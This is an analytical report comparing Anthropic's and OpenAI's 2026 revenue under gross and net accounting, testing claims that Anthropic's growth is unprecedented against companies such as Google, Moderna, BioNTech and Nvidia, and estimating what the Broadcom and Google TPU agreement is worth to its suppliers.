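| Version | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ahead in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | $30 billion | $24–25 billion | Anthropic |
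| Dresser's memo | $22 billion | $24 billion | OpenAI |
| Both gross, using Semafor's figure | $30 billion | $32–33 billion | OpenAI |
| Both net, using the 6–10% reduction | $27–28 billion | $24–25 billion | Anthropic |

The last two rows are both fair comparisons but give opposite answers. Switching OpenAI to gross reporting turns each $20 it records on an Azure sale into $100. Switching Anthropic to net reporting turns each $100 it records on a cloud sale into $84, at the 2025 average. The change of method therefore raises OpenAI's revenue figure much more than it lowers Anthropic's, even if the two companies sell similar amounts through the platforms.

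Gross figures measure what customers spend on each company's models, wherever they buy them, and are better for judging market share. By that measure, OpenAI was ahead in early April. Net figures measure what each company receives after resellers take their cut. They're more useful for judging what a company can spend, though Anthropic has to pay for the computing used in its sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI mostly doesn't for sales through Azure.

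On a gross basis, Albergotti was therefore right that Anthropic had not yet overtaken OpenAI. Dresser reached the same ranking through what was meant to be a net comparison, but the $8 billion figure in that comparison looks too large.

### What the S-1 shows about the fees

The net comparison depends on how much of Anthropic's revenue went to the cloud platforms. In 2025 that share was about 7.7%, or $351 million in fees on $4,585 million in revenue. The same share of $30 billion is $2.3 billion, which leaves $27.7 billion and is consistent with the estimate Axios reported.

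The share was probably much higher in 2026. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that fees to channel partners had risen by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*). The headline gives this increase as the total, which is nearly right because Anthropic spent only $120 million on sales, marketing and partnerships combined in the first half of 2025. Total fees for the first half of 2026 must therefore be between $2.7 billion and $2.82 billion, or about 17% of the half-year's revenue.

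Taking 17% off $30 billion leaves about $25 billion, which would put Anthropic level with OpenAI.

The platforms handled close to half of Anthropic's sales in both periods, so greater use of them doesn't explain the rise from 7.7% to 17%. If they received all of the fees, their average cut must have risen from 16 cents on the dollar to about 35.

The profit-sharing arrangement with Amazon could have had this effect. If the platform takes half of the gross profit, its cut rises whenever Claude becomes cheaper to run. A cut of 35 cents implies a gross profit of 70 cents on the dollar, compared with 32 cents in 2025. That is a big increase, but Anthropic's costs also fell a lot relative to revenue. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported that compute and infrastructure costs fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. These costs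 include training new models, so the cost of serving customers could well have been only 30% of revenue.

Alternatively, some of the $2.7 billion may have gone to the software companies and consulting firms that Anthropic also sells through, since "channel partners" may include them. In that case, the platforms' share of revenue was below 17%, and the estimate Axios reported may be about right. PYMNTS reported that The Information also put the platforms' share at roughly a tenth, though that was a projection for the years to 2029.

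A deduction of 8% to 17% seems reasonable for April, which puts Anthropic's net run rate between $25 billion and $27.7 billion. Anthropic was probably a little ahead of OpenAI on this basis, though the two might have been level.

The total paid to Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the first quarter of 2026 would settle the comparison. If it exceeded 20% of revenue, Anthropic was behind OpenAI even if OpenAI's figure was the lower estimate of $24 billion. For Dresser's claim to be correct, the share would have to be about 27%. The filed figures don't rule that out for a single quarter, but it would be odd for the share to have been 8% in 2025, 27% in early spring and 17% for the half-year.

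### Recognized revenue

OpenAI still had more recognized revenue than Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. The Information reported OpenAI's revenue as roughly $5.7 billion, according to Augment, about $1 billion more than Anthropic reported in its filing. Using the same accounting method for both companies would widen the gap, whether by counting OpenAI's partner sales in full or by subtracting the platforms' fees from Anthropic's revenue.

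Anthropic could have a higher run rate than OpenAI but lower first-quarter revenue because most of its growth came late in the quarter. OpenAI was growing more slowly, so its annualized first-quarter revenue of $23 billion was close to its run rate of $24 billion to $25 billion.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter, with revenue of $11.56 billion. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI was growing, so its second-quarter revenue was presumably lower. If it grew by the same percentage each quarter, its second-quarter revenue was about $7.5 billion.

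| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | about $5.7 billion |
| Second | $11.56 billion | about $7.5 billion (estimated) |
| Third | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |

Anthropic's lead in the second quarter was narrower if both companies' sales are counted gross. Albergotti's figures would raise OpenAI's revenue by 33% and Asplund's by 40%, which would bring the estimated $7.5 billion to about $10 billion to $10.5 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion, so an error in the estimate could mean that OpenAI was ahead. Anthropic's lead in the third quarter is clearer on either basis. Raising OpenAI's $10 billion by 40% gives $14 billion, which is $3 billion less than Anthropic recorded. On a net basis, Anthropic's revenue falls by 17% to about $14 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

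None of this affects profit in dollars, because a company that counts the platform's cut as revenue also counts it as an expense. Operating results are therefore a useful check on which company was doing better. OpenAI's operating margin in the first quarter was around minus 122%, according to the same report from The Information, which implies a loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion, going by Rijo's figures. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, while Sacra puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 15%, or a profit of about $2.5 billion. The two companies may not adjust for the same costs, but different definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than $13 billion.

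Comparing profit margins takes more care than comparing profits in dollars, because the accounting method changes the revenue that profit is divided by. An adjusted profit of $2.5 billion is 15% of Anthropic's revenue as filed, but about 18% of its revenue after subtracting partner fees.

### The $20 billion difference in the autumn

By September, the difference between the two companies' accounting methods, when applied to OpenAI's revenue, had grown to about $20 billion. That month, many news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. In October, the Axios article *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* cited sources who said that figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. Under OpenAI's usual method, it was about $50 billion.

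The proportional effect had hardly changed since the spring, as adding $20 billion to $50 billion is a 40% increase, the same as in Asplund's estimate for February. If OpenAI still received 20% of its partners' sales of its models, those sales were about $25 billion a year, and OpenAI was recording $5 billion of that. The actual terms may have varied more by then, because OpenAI had begun selling through Amazon, where demand was "frankly staggering" according to Dresser's memo.

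The $70 billion figure allows a comparison of both companies' run rates at the end of September on the same basis. The next table uses the estimate of $71 billion for Anthropic on that date and subtracts 17% for the net comparison.

| Basis, end of September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own method | $71 billion | $50 billion | $21 billion |
| Both gross | $71 billion | $70 billion | $1 billion |
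| Both net | $59 billion | $50 billion | $9 billion |

Comparing OpenAI's $70 billion with Anthropic's $71 billion in September is fair, and it puts Anthropic ahead by $1 billion. Using the $50 billion figure for OpenAI instead makes that lead look about 20 times as large.

Axios had warned in September that the headline figures of the time, $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, were not directly comparable, but it concluded that accounting couldn't explain the whole $25 billion gap. It tested this only by reducing Anthropic's figure, which left a lead of $19 billion to $21 billion. Raising OpenAI's figure by 40% instead gives $56 billion and cuts the lead to $9 billion. Anthropic was ahead either way, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which company's figure is adjusted.

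The near tie at the end of September also fits Mowshowitz's judgment that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter. Anthropic pulled ahead again in October, when its run rate rose to about $81 billion. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarized in December. On a gross basis, that would still be around $70 billion.

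The date on which Anthropic took the lead therefore depends on the measure:

| Measure | When Anthropic first led |
|---|---|
| Run rates, each by its own method | Second half of March 2026 |
| Run rates, both net | Probably by early April, almost certainly by May |
| Run rates, both gross | Probably May |
| Recognized revenue, each by its own method | Second quarter |
| Recognized revenue, both gross | Probably the second quarter, clearly by the third |

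The May dates depend on an estimate of OpenAI's run rate. If it grew steadily from $25 billion in late March to $50 billion in late September, it was about $30 billion in mid-May, or $40 billion to $43 billion gross. Anthropic had reached $47 billion by then, or about $39 billion net.

### How the forecasts turned out

Epoch AI had projected that the two companies' run rates would meet in August 2026 at about $43 billion. On the headline figures, they met almost five months earlier, at about $25 billion. That date was still within Epoch AI's 90% range, which began in February.

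The headline figures are the right ones for judging this forecast. Epoch AI built its trends from company statements and press reports, so its data reflected each company's own way of counting revenue.

Nearly all of the error in Epoch AI's projection came from underestimating Anthropic's run rate. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would grow 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, with the two meeting at $43 billion in mid-August. Traced back to 22 March, those trends give about $26 billion for OpenAI and $17 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's actual run rate was within about $2 billion of its trend, while Anthropic's was nearly 50% above its trend.

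If Anthropic's revenue had followed Epoch AI's slower trend of sevenfold growth a year, it would not have passed OpenAI's until December 2026. That trend was based on a slowdown that ended just as Anthropic entered its fastest period of growth. The resulting forecast was therefore less accurate than the one from the faster trend, even though it was based on a more careful reading of the data.

The companies' own forecasts implied an even later date. Epoch AI cited reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2-fold in 2026. The top of Anthropic's projection was fourfold growth. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's run rate was $20 billion and Anthropic's was $9 billion, so at those growth rates Anthropic would have caught up around May 2027. Both companies beat these forecasts. OpenAI's forecast implied a run rate of $44 billion at the end of December, and the company passed that by the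 end of September.

Amodei came closer in December 2025 by suggesting that Anthropic would pass OpenAI within a year. Garfinkle (2026) called this prophetic in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, and by the end of October Anthropic had passed OpenAI on both gross and net figures. The prediction was bolder than it sounds, because fourfold growth would have left Anthropic $8 billion short of OpenAI's budget for the end of 2026. Amodei evidently expected Anthropic to beat the forecast it had given investors, or OpenAI to miss its own.

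## Testing the claim that no company has grown this fast

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 5.7-fold from about $2 billion between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. None of the most likely rivals for the record grew as much in six months from a similar size. BioNTech, Moderna and Nvidia each beat Anthropic on some other measure, so the claim that no company has grown this fast is true only in a narrower form.

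Jim VandeHei wrote in Axios on 13 April 2026 that he could find no company, even in oil or wartime manufacturing, that had "scaled organic revenue this quickly at this level". That wording excludes companies that grew by buying others or that grew quickly while still small. VandeHei compared Anthropic with Google, Zoom, Snowflake, Standard Oil and OpenAI, but did not list the other companies he had checked.

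Similar claims about AI companies had circulated for a year. In May 2025, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) credited OpenAI with the fastest revenue growth in the history of technology. That September, Anthropic called itself the fastest-growing technology company ever, because its run rate had risen from $1 billion to $5 billion in eight months.

### Rules for a fair comparison

- Use the same measure for both companies. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's $30 billion run rate with what S&P 500 companies had sold over the previous twelve months, and found that only about 130 were bigger. Anthropic's own sales over the twelve months to March were $8.9 billion.
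- Start both companies at the same size. It is much easier to grow tenfold from $10 million than from $10 billion.
- Keep dollars and multiples apart. Dollars added favor the company that starts bigger, and multiples favor the one that starts smaller.
- Adjust for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 65% between 2005 and 2025.
- Treat acquisitions and government contracts the same way on both sides.

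### Google from 2002 to 2005

VandeHei wrote that Google grew from about $400 million to $6 billion between 2002 and 2005, and that Anthropic had "covered nearly four times more ground in a single quarter". The arithmetic is right, since $21 billion divided by $5.6 billion is 3.75, but it divides the rise in Anthropic's run rate by the rise in Google's annual revenue.

Both companies have filed quarterly revenue, which allows a direct comparison.

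1. Google's revenue was about $0.19 billion in the last quarter of 2002 and $1.92 billion in the last quarter of 2005, a rise of $1.73 billion.
2. Anthropic's was $2.04 billion in the last quarter of 2025, going by Sacra's totals, and $4.73 billion in the next quarter. That is a rise of $2.69 billion.
3. Dividing the second rise by the first gives 1.6.
4. In 2025 dollars, Google's rise was about $2.8 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's.

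| Comparison | Google, three years | Anthropic, one quarter | Anthropic's rise divided by Google's |
|---|---|---|---|
| VandeHei's | $5.6 billion | $21 billion | 3.8 |
| Filed quarterly revenue | $1.7 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.6 |
| The same, in 2025 dollars | $2.8 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.0 |

So Anthropic grew about as much as Google did, not four times as much, but in one quarter rather than three years.

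The corrected version still breaks the rule about starting size, because Anthropic began the quarter more than ten times as big as Google was in 2002. A better test compares the two companies from similar starting revenues. Google's annual revenue was $440 million in 2002 and took three years to reach $6.1 billion. Anthropic's was $386 million in 2024, and its trailing twelve-month revenue passed $6.1 billion around the middle of February 2026, less than 14 months after the end of 2024. Adjusting for inflation hardly changes this result, because it raises Google's starting and ending revenues by similar proportions.

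The difference between gross and net reporting matters less in the comparison with Google than in the one with OpenAI. Google counts everything advertisers pay as revenue, including the part it passes on to the websites that carry the ads, much as Anthropic counts the cloud platforms' cut. Google switched to this method while preparing to go public in 2004, which raised its reported 2003 revenue from $962 million to $1,466 million.

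### Zoom, Snowflake, Salesforce and Standard Oil

Zoom's revenue roughly quadrupled during the pandemic, as VandeHei said. Its accounts show a rise from $623 million in the year to January 2020 to $2,651 million the next year. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, though it started from a smaller base than Zoom's.

Zoom's best quarter comes much closer to matching Anthropic's growth. Its revenue doubled from $328 million to $664 million in the three months to July 2020. Anthropic's grew 2.1-fold, from $376 million to $787 million, in the second quarter of 2025. Their growth rates diverged in the following quarter, when Zoom grew by 17% and Anthropic by 76%.

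Snowflake, which stores and analyzes companies' data, is a good comparison for Anthropic because it also charges mainly by use. VandeHei wrote that Snowflake took a decade to reach $1 billion and Anthropic three years. But Anthropic's run rate reached $1 billion about four years after its founding and less than two years after it began selling Claude, so the three-year figure matches neither starting point. Snowflake's quarterly revenue first reached an annual pace of $1 billion in mid-2021, nine years after its founding and about six after its product became generally available. Anthropic was faster from either starting point, but the comparison has to use the same one for both companies.

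The comparison with Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has the same problem. VentureBeat wrote that Salesforce took about 20 years to reach $30 billion in annual revenue and that Anthropic did it in under three. Salesforce actually took almost 24 years from its founding, and some of its growth came from buying Tableau and Slack. Anthropic had reached only a run rate of $30 billion. Its revenue over twelve months did not pass $30 billion until around the end of August 2026, nearly three and a half years after Claude's launch.

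Salesforce spent most of its years before reaching $30 billion just becoming a large company. The investor Tunguz notes that it took ten years to reach its first $1 billion of annual recurring revenue. Comparing companies by the time from founding to $30 billion therefore mixes a slow start with later growth, but VandeHei's claim concerns only the later growth.

The Standard Oil example can't test the claim, because VandeHei gave no revenue for it. He wrote that John D. Rockefeller had near-monopolistic control of the oil industry by 1904, after 34 years, which describes market share rather than revenue growth. The 34-year figure also overstates how long Standard Oil took to dominate the industry, since it controlled around 90% of US refining by about 1880. It got there largely by buying competitors, so its growth wouldn't count as "organic" either.

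### The vaccine makers and Nvidia

VandeHei did not mention Moderna, BioNTech or Nvidia, the companies most likely to disprove the claim. Moderna and BioNTech developed the two main mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, BioNTech in partnership with Pfizer, and went from almost no product sales to billions of dollars a quarter in 2021. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on, and its sales began rising sharply in the spring of 2023.

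The next table groups companies by their revenue in the starting quarter. The multiples come from reported quarterly revenue, except in the last row, which is an estimate because the period does not match one of Anthropic's accounting quarters.

| Company and starting quarter | Starting revenue | After one quarter | After two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, to April 2020 | $0.33 billion | 2.0-fold | 2.4-fold |
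| Anthropic, to March 2025 | $0.38 billion | 2.1-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Moderna, to December 2020 | $0.57 billion | 3.4-fold | 7.6-fold |
| Moderna, to March 2021 | $1.94 billion | 2.2-fold | 2.6-fold |
| BioNTech, to March 2021 | €2.05 billion | 2.6-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Anthropic, to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 2.3-fold | 5.7-fold |
| Nvidia, to April 2023 | $7.19 billion | 1.9-fold | 2.5-fold |
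| Anthropic, to about May 2026 | $7.2 billion | about 1.9-fold | about 2.6-fold |

Moderna grew much faster than Anthropic from around half a billion dollars. BioNTech, which started slightly bigger than Anthropic at about $2.5 billion (€2.05 billion at the exchange rate of the time), also grew faster for one quarter. Anthropic fell short of BioNTech's growth in the quarter that prompted VandeHei's column. Based on filed revenue, the claim was not quite right when he made it, unless his other conditions exclude BioNTech.

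The second quarter of 2026 changed the result. Anthropic grew by 144%, according to Nolan, whereas BioNTech grew by only 15% in its next quarter because vaccine sales leveled off once the first large orders had gone out.

Nvidia is the closest match at the size Anthropic had reached by April. Its revenue for the three months to April 2023 was equivalent to $29 billion a year, and it nearly doubled in the following quarter. Anthropic grew at about the same rate from that size. The estimates are too rough to show which company grew faster, so Anthropic has a clear record for how quickly it reached $30 billion but not for its growth from there.

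Comparisons over a full year favor the vaccine makers on multiples and Nvidia on dollars.

| Company | First year | Next year | Multiple | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioNTech, 2020 to 2021 | €0.48 billion | €19.0 billion | 39 | €18.5 billion |
| Moderna, 2020 to 2021 | $0.80 billion | $18.5 billion | 23 | $17.7 billion |
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | $0.39 billion | $4.6 billion | 12 | $4.2 billion |
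| Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 (nine months only) | $4.6 billion | $33.2 billion | 7.3 | $28.7 billion |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2024 to 2025 | $60.9 billion | $130.5 billion | 2.1 | $69.6 billion |

Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so the last row covers roughly the calendar years 2023 and 2024. Nvidia also leads in revenue added in a single quarter. According to the filed figures Rijo quotes, its revenue rose by $10.3 billion in the three months to October 2025, compared with $6.8 billion in Anthropic's best quarter.

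BioNTech's revenue understates sales of the vaccine, because most of it was a share of the profit on Pfizer's sales. Pfizer recorded $36.8 billion from the same vaccine in 2021, up from $154 million in 2020. No Anthropic or OpenAI product has grown by that much in a year, though Pfizer's total revenue only about doubled because the company was already huge.

### What "organic" excludes

In finance, organic growth usually means growth that doesn't come from acquisitions. That definition excludes Standard Oil and part of Salesforce's growth. Moderna and BioNTech still qualify, because they made their money from vaccines they had developed. Nvidia does too, since its last very large acquisition, the networking company Mellanox, closed in 2020, three years before the surge.

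VandeHei seems to have meant something wider. He wrote that many of America's biggest companies had grown through acquisitions or government contracts, whereas Anthropic had "customers lining up to buy". Governments bought most of the COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, so this definition excludes both vaccine makers but still includes Zoom, Nvidia and OpenAI.

The wider definition is reasonable, because a government that orders hundreds of millions of doses in an emergency is a very different customer from thousands of businesses that each decide how much to spend. That difference affects what can be inferred about the product from the growth, or how long the growth will last, but a sale to a government is still a sale. Anyone who leaves out government contracts should say so, because few readers will assume that "organic" excludes them.

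In research on historical growth rates, Morgan Stanley found that most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there through mergers and acquisitions. Limiting the ranking to organic growth therefore leaves far fewer companies to compare.

### OpenAI

OpenAI grew faster than Anthropic did in its first year of substantial sales. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $28 million in 2022, according to You and Bye, and FutureSearch put its 2023 revenue at $1 billion, about 36 times as much. Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold in the equivalent year, from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so nearly all of OpenAI's 2022 revenue came from earlier, much less popular products.

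Anthropic was faster at every later stage. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's run rate grew 3.2-fold a year from the end of 2023, when it was $2 billion, to August 2025, when it was $13 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed almost 16 months to get from $2 billion to $9 billion, while Anthropic took about nine months.

The gap was even wider above $20 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. It doubled to $40 billion in seven or eight months, reaching that level in August 2026, according to an internal message described by Axios. Anthropic's run rate went from $20 billion to $40 billion in about two months, between early March and early May. Counting OpenAI's cloud sales in full would raise both its starting and ending figures, so its growth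 rate would not change much.

### Searching all companies instead of a few

VandeHei tested the claim by looking for a counterexample. This method can disprove the claim but not prove it, and it works badly if the searcher thinks mainly of famous technology companies. A better method is to start from a database of all companies of a given size and count how many grew as fast.

Eaton Vance, an investment manager, calls this using a base rate. If a company with $5 billion in sales forecasts growth of 10% a year for five years, an analyst first works out what share of companies that size have grown that fast for that long, then updates the estimate as new results come in. Eaton Vance's example was OpenAI's projection that its revenue would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. No listed US company of a similar initial size had grown that fast between 1950 and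 2024, according to iTiger's *Oracle's Guidance Exceeds Expectations, But Historical Data Paints a Cautious Picture*.

Anthropic had $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025, which puts it in nearly the same size group. OpenAI projects an unprecedented 39-fold increase over five years, and the same increase would take Anthropic to about $180 billion in 2030. If Anthropic brings in $20 billion to $23 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, its revenue for the year will be about $55 billion. It could then reach $180 billion by growing 34% a year for the next four years. Many large technology companies have sustained that growth rate for that long, although they started from far smaller bases.

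This is better evidence for VandeHei than any of his own examples, but the database covers listed US companies, so it misses private ones and most foreign ones. Measuring growth over five years also hides short bursts like that of Moderna, whose annual revenue had fallen below $7 billion by 2023.

Epoch AI ran a similar search for US companies that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within a decade. It found only seven in fifty years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*, and the fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. Nvidia took six on unadjusted figures, from the fiscal year that ended in January 2019 to the one that ended in January 2025, though adjusting for inflation would move its start back a year and make it seven. Anthropic's twelve-month sales passed $10 billion in April 2026. They have not reached $100 billion, since Sacra put even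 its run rate at only about $80 billion at the end of October, but Anthropic would break the record by years if they did so in 2027 or 2028.

### Growth from catching up with OpenAI

You and Bye cautioned that Anthropic achieved its growth rates while overtaking a larger rival. A company in second place can grow faster than its market by gaining share, but only until it has most of the market. They suggested removing this effect by adding the two companies' revenue together.

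| Period | Combined run rate at start | Combined run rate at end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | 4.6-fold |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion | $105 billion | 3.5-fold |

Epoch AI put the 2026 pace at 7.5-fold a year. Anthropic's own run rate grew about sevenfold between the end of December and the end of July, so the combined multiple is only half as large. But the combined growth got faster each year as the total got bigger, whereas growth normally slows. You and Bye concluded that both companies were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster.

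The combined totals mix Anthropic's gross figures with OpenAI's partly net ones. If OpenAI's run rate is raised by 40% at both dates to count its partners' sales in full, the combined total rises from $37 billion to $121 billion, or 3.3-fold, so the mismatch exaggerates the growth slightly. You and Bye also warned that growth might already be slowing within the year, because the total nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took around four months to double again, but they considered the dates too uncertain to take these calculations literally.

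The caveat is useful for forecasting Anthropic's revenue, but it is a weaker objection to a historical record, because other record-holders were also catching up with larger rivals. Google's revenue was less than half of Yahoo's in 2002 and had overtaken it by 2005. Google's revenue grew 14-fold over those years, but the two companies' combined revenue grew only eightfold, and some of that came from Yahoo's acquisitions. A comparison that combines Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's should therefore also combine Google's with Yahoo's.

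By the same comparison, the AI companies grew faster than the vaccine makers from a similar size. Pfizer's and Moderna's COVID-19 vaccines brought in $12.0 billion in the second quarter of 2021 and 1.6 times as much two quarters later. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $10.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.6 times as much two quarters later. But vaccine revenue had grown even faster just before that, rising from $5.2 billion to $12.0 billion in one quarter.

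### The strongest version that survives

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and more than seven times that in the first nine months of 2026, without large acquisitions. No other company in these comparisons multiplied its revenue that much in a year after starting from more than $4 billion annually. Moderna and BioNTech had less than $1 billion in revenue in the year before their surges. Nvidia was already much bigger when its AI sales took off in 2023, and it did not triple its revenue in either of the next two fiscal years.

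This version of the claim doesn't depend on the run-rate formula or on leaving out government contracts. It also holds under net reporting, because taking 17% off the 2026 figure for partners' fees and nothing off the 2025 figure still leaves a sixfold increase. It covers only the companies that people have thought to check, so an obscure private or foreign company could still disprove it. VandeHei could not have made this claim in April, because most of the growth behind it came after the column appeared.

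## What the Google and Broadcom agreement was worth to its suppliers

If Anthropic takes all the capacity in the April agreement, Broadcom will probably sell about $70 billion of chips and networking equipment for it. That is more than twice the run rate Anthropic announced in the same post. Broadcom has since agreed to lend Anthropic part of the money.

### The agreement and its condition

Anthropic's post gave the size of the deal only as "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from 2027. The figure of about 3.5 gigawatts comes from Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors filed the same day. Broadcom also wrote that Anthropic's use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", a condition that Anthropic's post left out. Broadcom did not define success or explain what would happen if Anthropic fell short. It added that the parties were still in talks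 with "operational and financial partners", so some arrangements for running and paying for the capacity were unsettled.

The new capacity came on top of about 1 gigawatt that Broadcom was already supplying in 2026. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind a $10 billion order for TPUs. The Next Web reported that a second order followed, for $11 billion.

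Broadcom announced two agreements with Google in the same filing, one to develop future TPUs and one to supply networking and other parts for Google's racks. The supply deal runs up to 2031, but Broadcom gave no end date for Anthropic's capacity.

### Who does what

Google designs the TPU and rents out computers that use it through Google Cloud. Broadcom turns Google's designs into chips that a factory can make, and supplies them along with the networking chips that link them. Verdict reported that Anthropic rents some of its capacity through Google Cloud and gets some from TPUs that Broadcom supplies.

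In the first case, Anthropic is a very large cloud customer and pays Google. The second is more complicated. For the 2026 capacity, it works like this:

1. Broadcom supplies the chips. Its executives told analysts in June that it sells "only chips", not assembled racks, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.
2. Investors pay for the finished TPU systems, which Anthropic leases. Apollo (2026), an investment manager, announced in June that it was leading a $35 billion transaction for this with another manager, Blackstone.
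3. Five other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the data centers, according to Epoch AI. Fluidstack, which operates data centers for AI companies, rents them.
4. Broadcom supports much of the $35 billion if Anthropic stops paying, and Google supports the building loans if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Both promises have conditions.

The suppliers therefore carry part of the risk that their customer fails. On Broadcom's September earnings call, an analyst put the company's maximum exposure on the $35 billion at about $29 billion, and chief financial officer Amie Thuener did not dispute the figure.

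### Turning gigawatts into dollars

The financing of the 2026 capacity also gives a cost per gigawatt, which makes it possible to estimate the cost of the April agreement.

1. Start with the equipment. Investors put up $35 billion for slightly more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems, or about $35 billion per gigawatt.
2. Add the buildings. $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts is $10.6 billion per gigawatt, which brings the total to $45.6 billion. Equipment makes up 77% of that, close to the 80% that Tully gave for a typical data center.
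3. Divide the equipment between Broadcom and everyone else. In the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, valued the company's products at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. That leaves $5 billion to $15 billion for memory, servers and other equipment.
4. Multiply each part by 3.5.

| | Per gigawatt | For 3.5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's chips and networking | $20–30 billion | $70–105 billion |
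| Other equipment | $5–15 billion | $18–53 billion |
| Buildings | $10.6 billion | $37 billion |
| Total | $45.6 billion | $160 billion |

The total could be too low because loans often cover only part of a project's cost. Newer chips also cost more each, but Tan expected the cost per gigawatt to stay fairly stable because they also draw more power, so a gigawatt runs fewer of them.

The easiest mistake is to credit Broadcom with the whole $160 billion. Its own share is still uncertain, because there are several estimates of how much it sells per gigawatt:

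| Basis | Per gigawatt | Broadcom's revenue from 3.5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst's division of Broadcom's revenue outlook by planned gigawatts | $11–12 billion | $39–42 billion |
| Broadcom's earlier guidance, as another analyst recalled it | $15–20 billion | $53–70 billion |
| The two orders, if they were for the 1 gigawatt in 2026 | $21 billion | $74 billion |
| Tan in September | $20–30 billion | $70–105 billion |

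The lowest estimate probably reflects slow delivery rather than low prices. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, divided Broadcom's expected revenue by all the gigawatts its customers planned to install in 2027 and 2028. Tan replied that some of those gigawatts might not be in production by then, because data centers take a long time to build.

The other three estimates are consistent with around $20 billion per gigawatt, which would make the agreement worth $70 billion. Broadcom's chip business had an operating margin of 61% in the quarter to 2 August, so $70 billion of sales would produce about $43 billion of operating profit. The profit would probably be lower, because Broadcom earns a lower margin on TPUs than on networking chips.

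### Estimates and results

In April, Mizuho's analysts estimated $21 billion in revenue from Anthropic in 2026, equal to the total of the two known orders. They expected $42 billion in 2027, which is what 2 gigawatts would bring in at the same price, so they probably did not expect Anthropic to install all 3.5 gigawatts in the first year.

Broadcom doesn't publish its sales to each customer, but its totals allow a rough check. It expected about $58 billion of AI chip revenue in the fiscal year ending 1 November 2026. Custom processors such as TPUs made up about 60% of AI revenue in the second quarter and 73% in the third. If the other two quarters were within that range, processor sales for the year were about $37 billion to $40 billion. Tan expected Anthropic to become the largest buyer of these processors in 2027, which implies that another customer, presumably Google, bought more in 2026.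 Anthropic therefore bought less than half, or under $20 billion. Mizuho's $21 billion looks slightly high unless it included networking chips or deliveries in November and December.

Broadcom forecast AI revenue of $115 billion for fiscal 2027. By September, its customers planned to install about 10 gigawatts in 2027, and Anthropic accounted for 5 of them. Anthropic's proportional share of the revenue would be about $57 billion, well above Mizuho's $42 billion.

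But at $20 billion per gigawatt, the $115 billion forecast covers fewer than 6 of the 10 gigawatts across all customers. Anthropic's 5 gigawatts alone would cost $100 billion, leaving $15 billion for everyone else, even though Tan expected to sell Google tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year. If Anthropic gets half of the gigawatts the forecast covers, Broadcom will ship it about 3 gigawatts of chips in fiscal 2027 and the rest later. Expected shipments for each year are therefore a better basis for estimating Broadcom's revenue than the announced gigawatts.

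### The share price reaction

The 3% rise in Broadcom's shares that Varghese reported on 6 April came after regular trading ended, so it excludes that day's movement in the wider market. Broadcom was worth well over $1 trillion, so the rise added more than $30 billion to its value. That is plausible for agreements of this size, but the rise also reflects the Google agreements, so it does not show how much investors thought Anthropic's part was worth.

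From the next morning, the share price also reflected the wider market. The usual correction is to multiply the market's return by the share's beta, which measures how strongly the share normally moves with the market, and subtract the result from the share's own return. If a chip company's shares have a beta of 1.5 and rise 4% on a day when the market rises 2%, the market accounts for 3 percentage points of the rise, which leaves 1 point for company news.

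The Next Web reported a share price move for Broadcom but not for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Any effect on Alphabet's shares would have been hard to isolate. Alphabet gained from demand for its chips, but Anthropic would get some of them without going through Google Cloud, and most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising.

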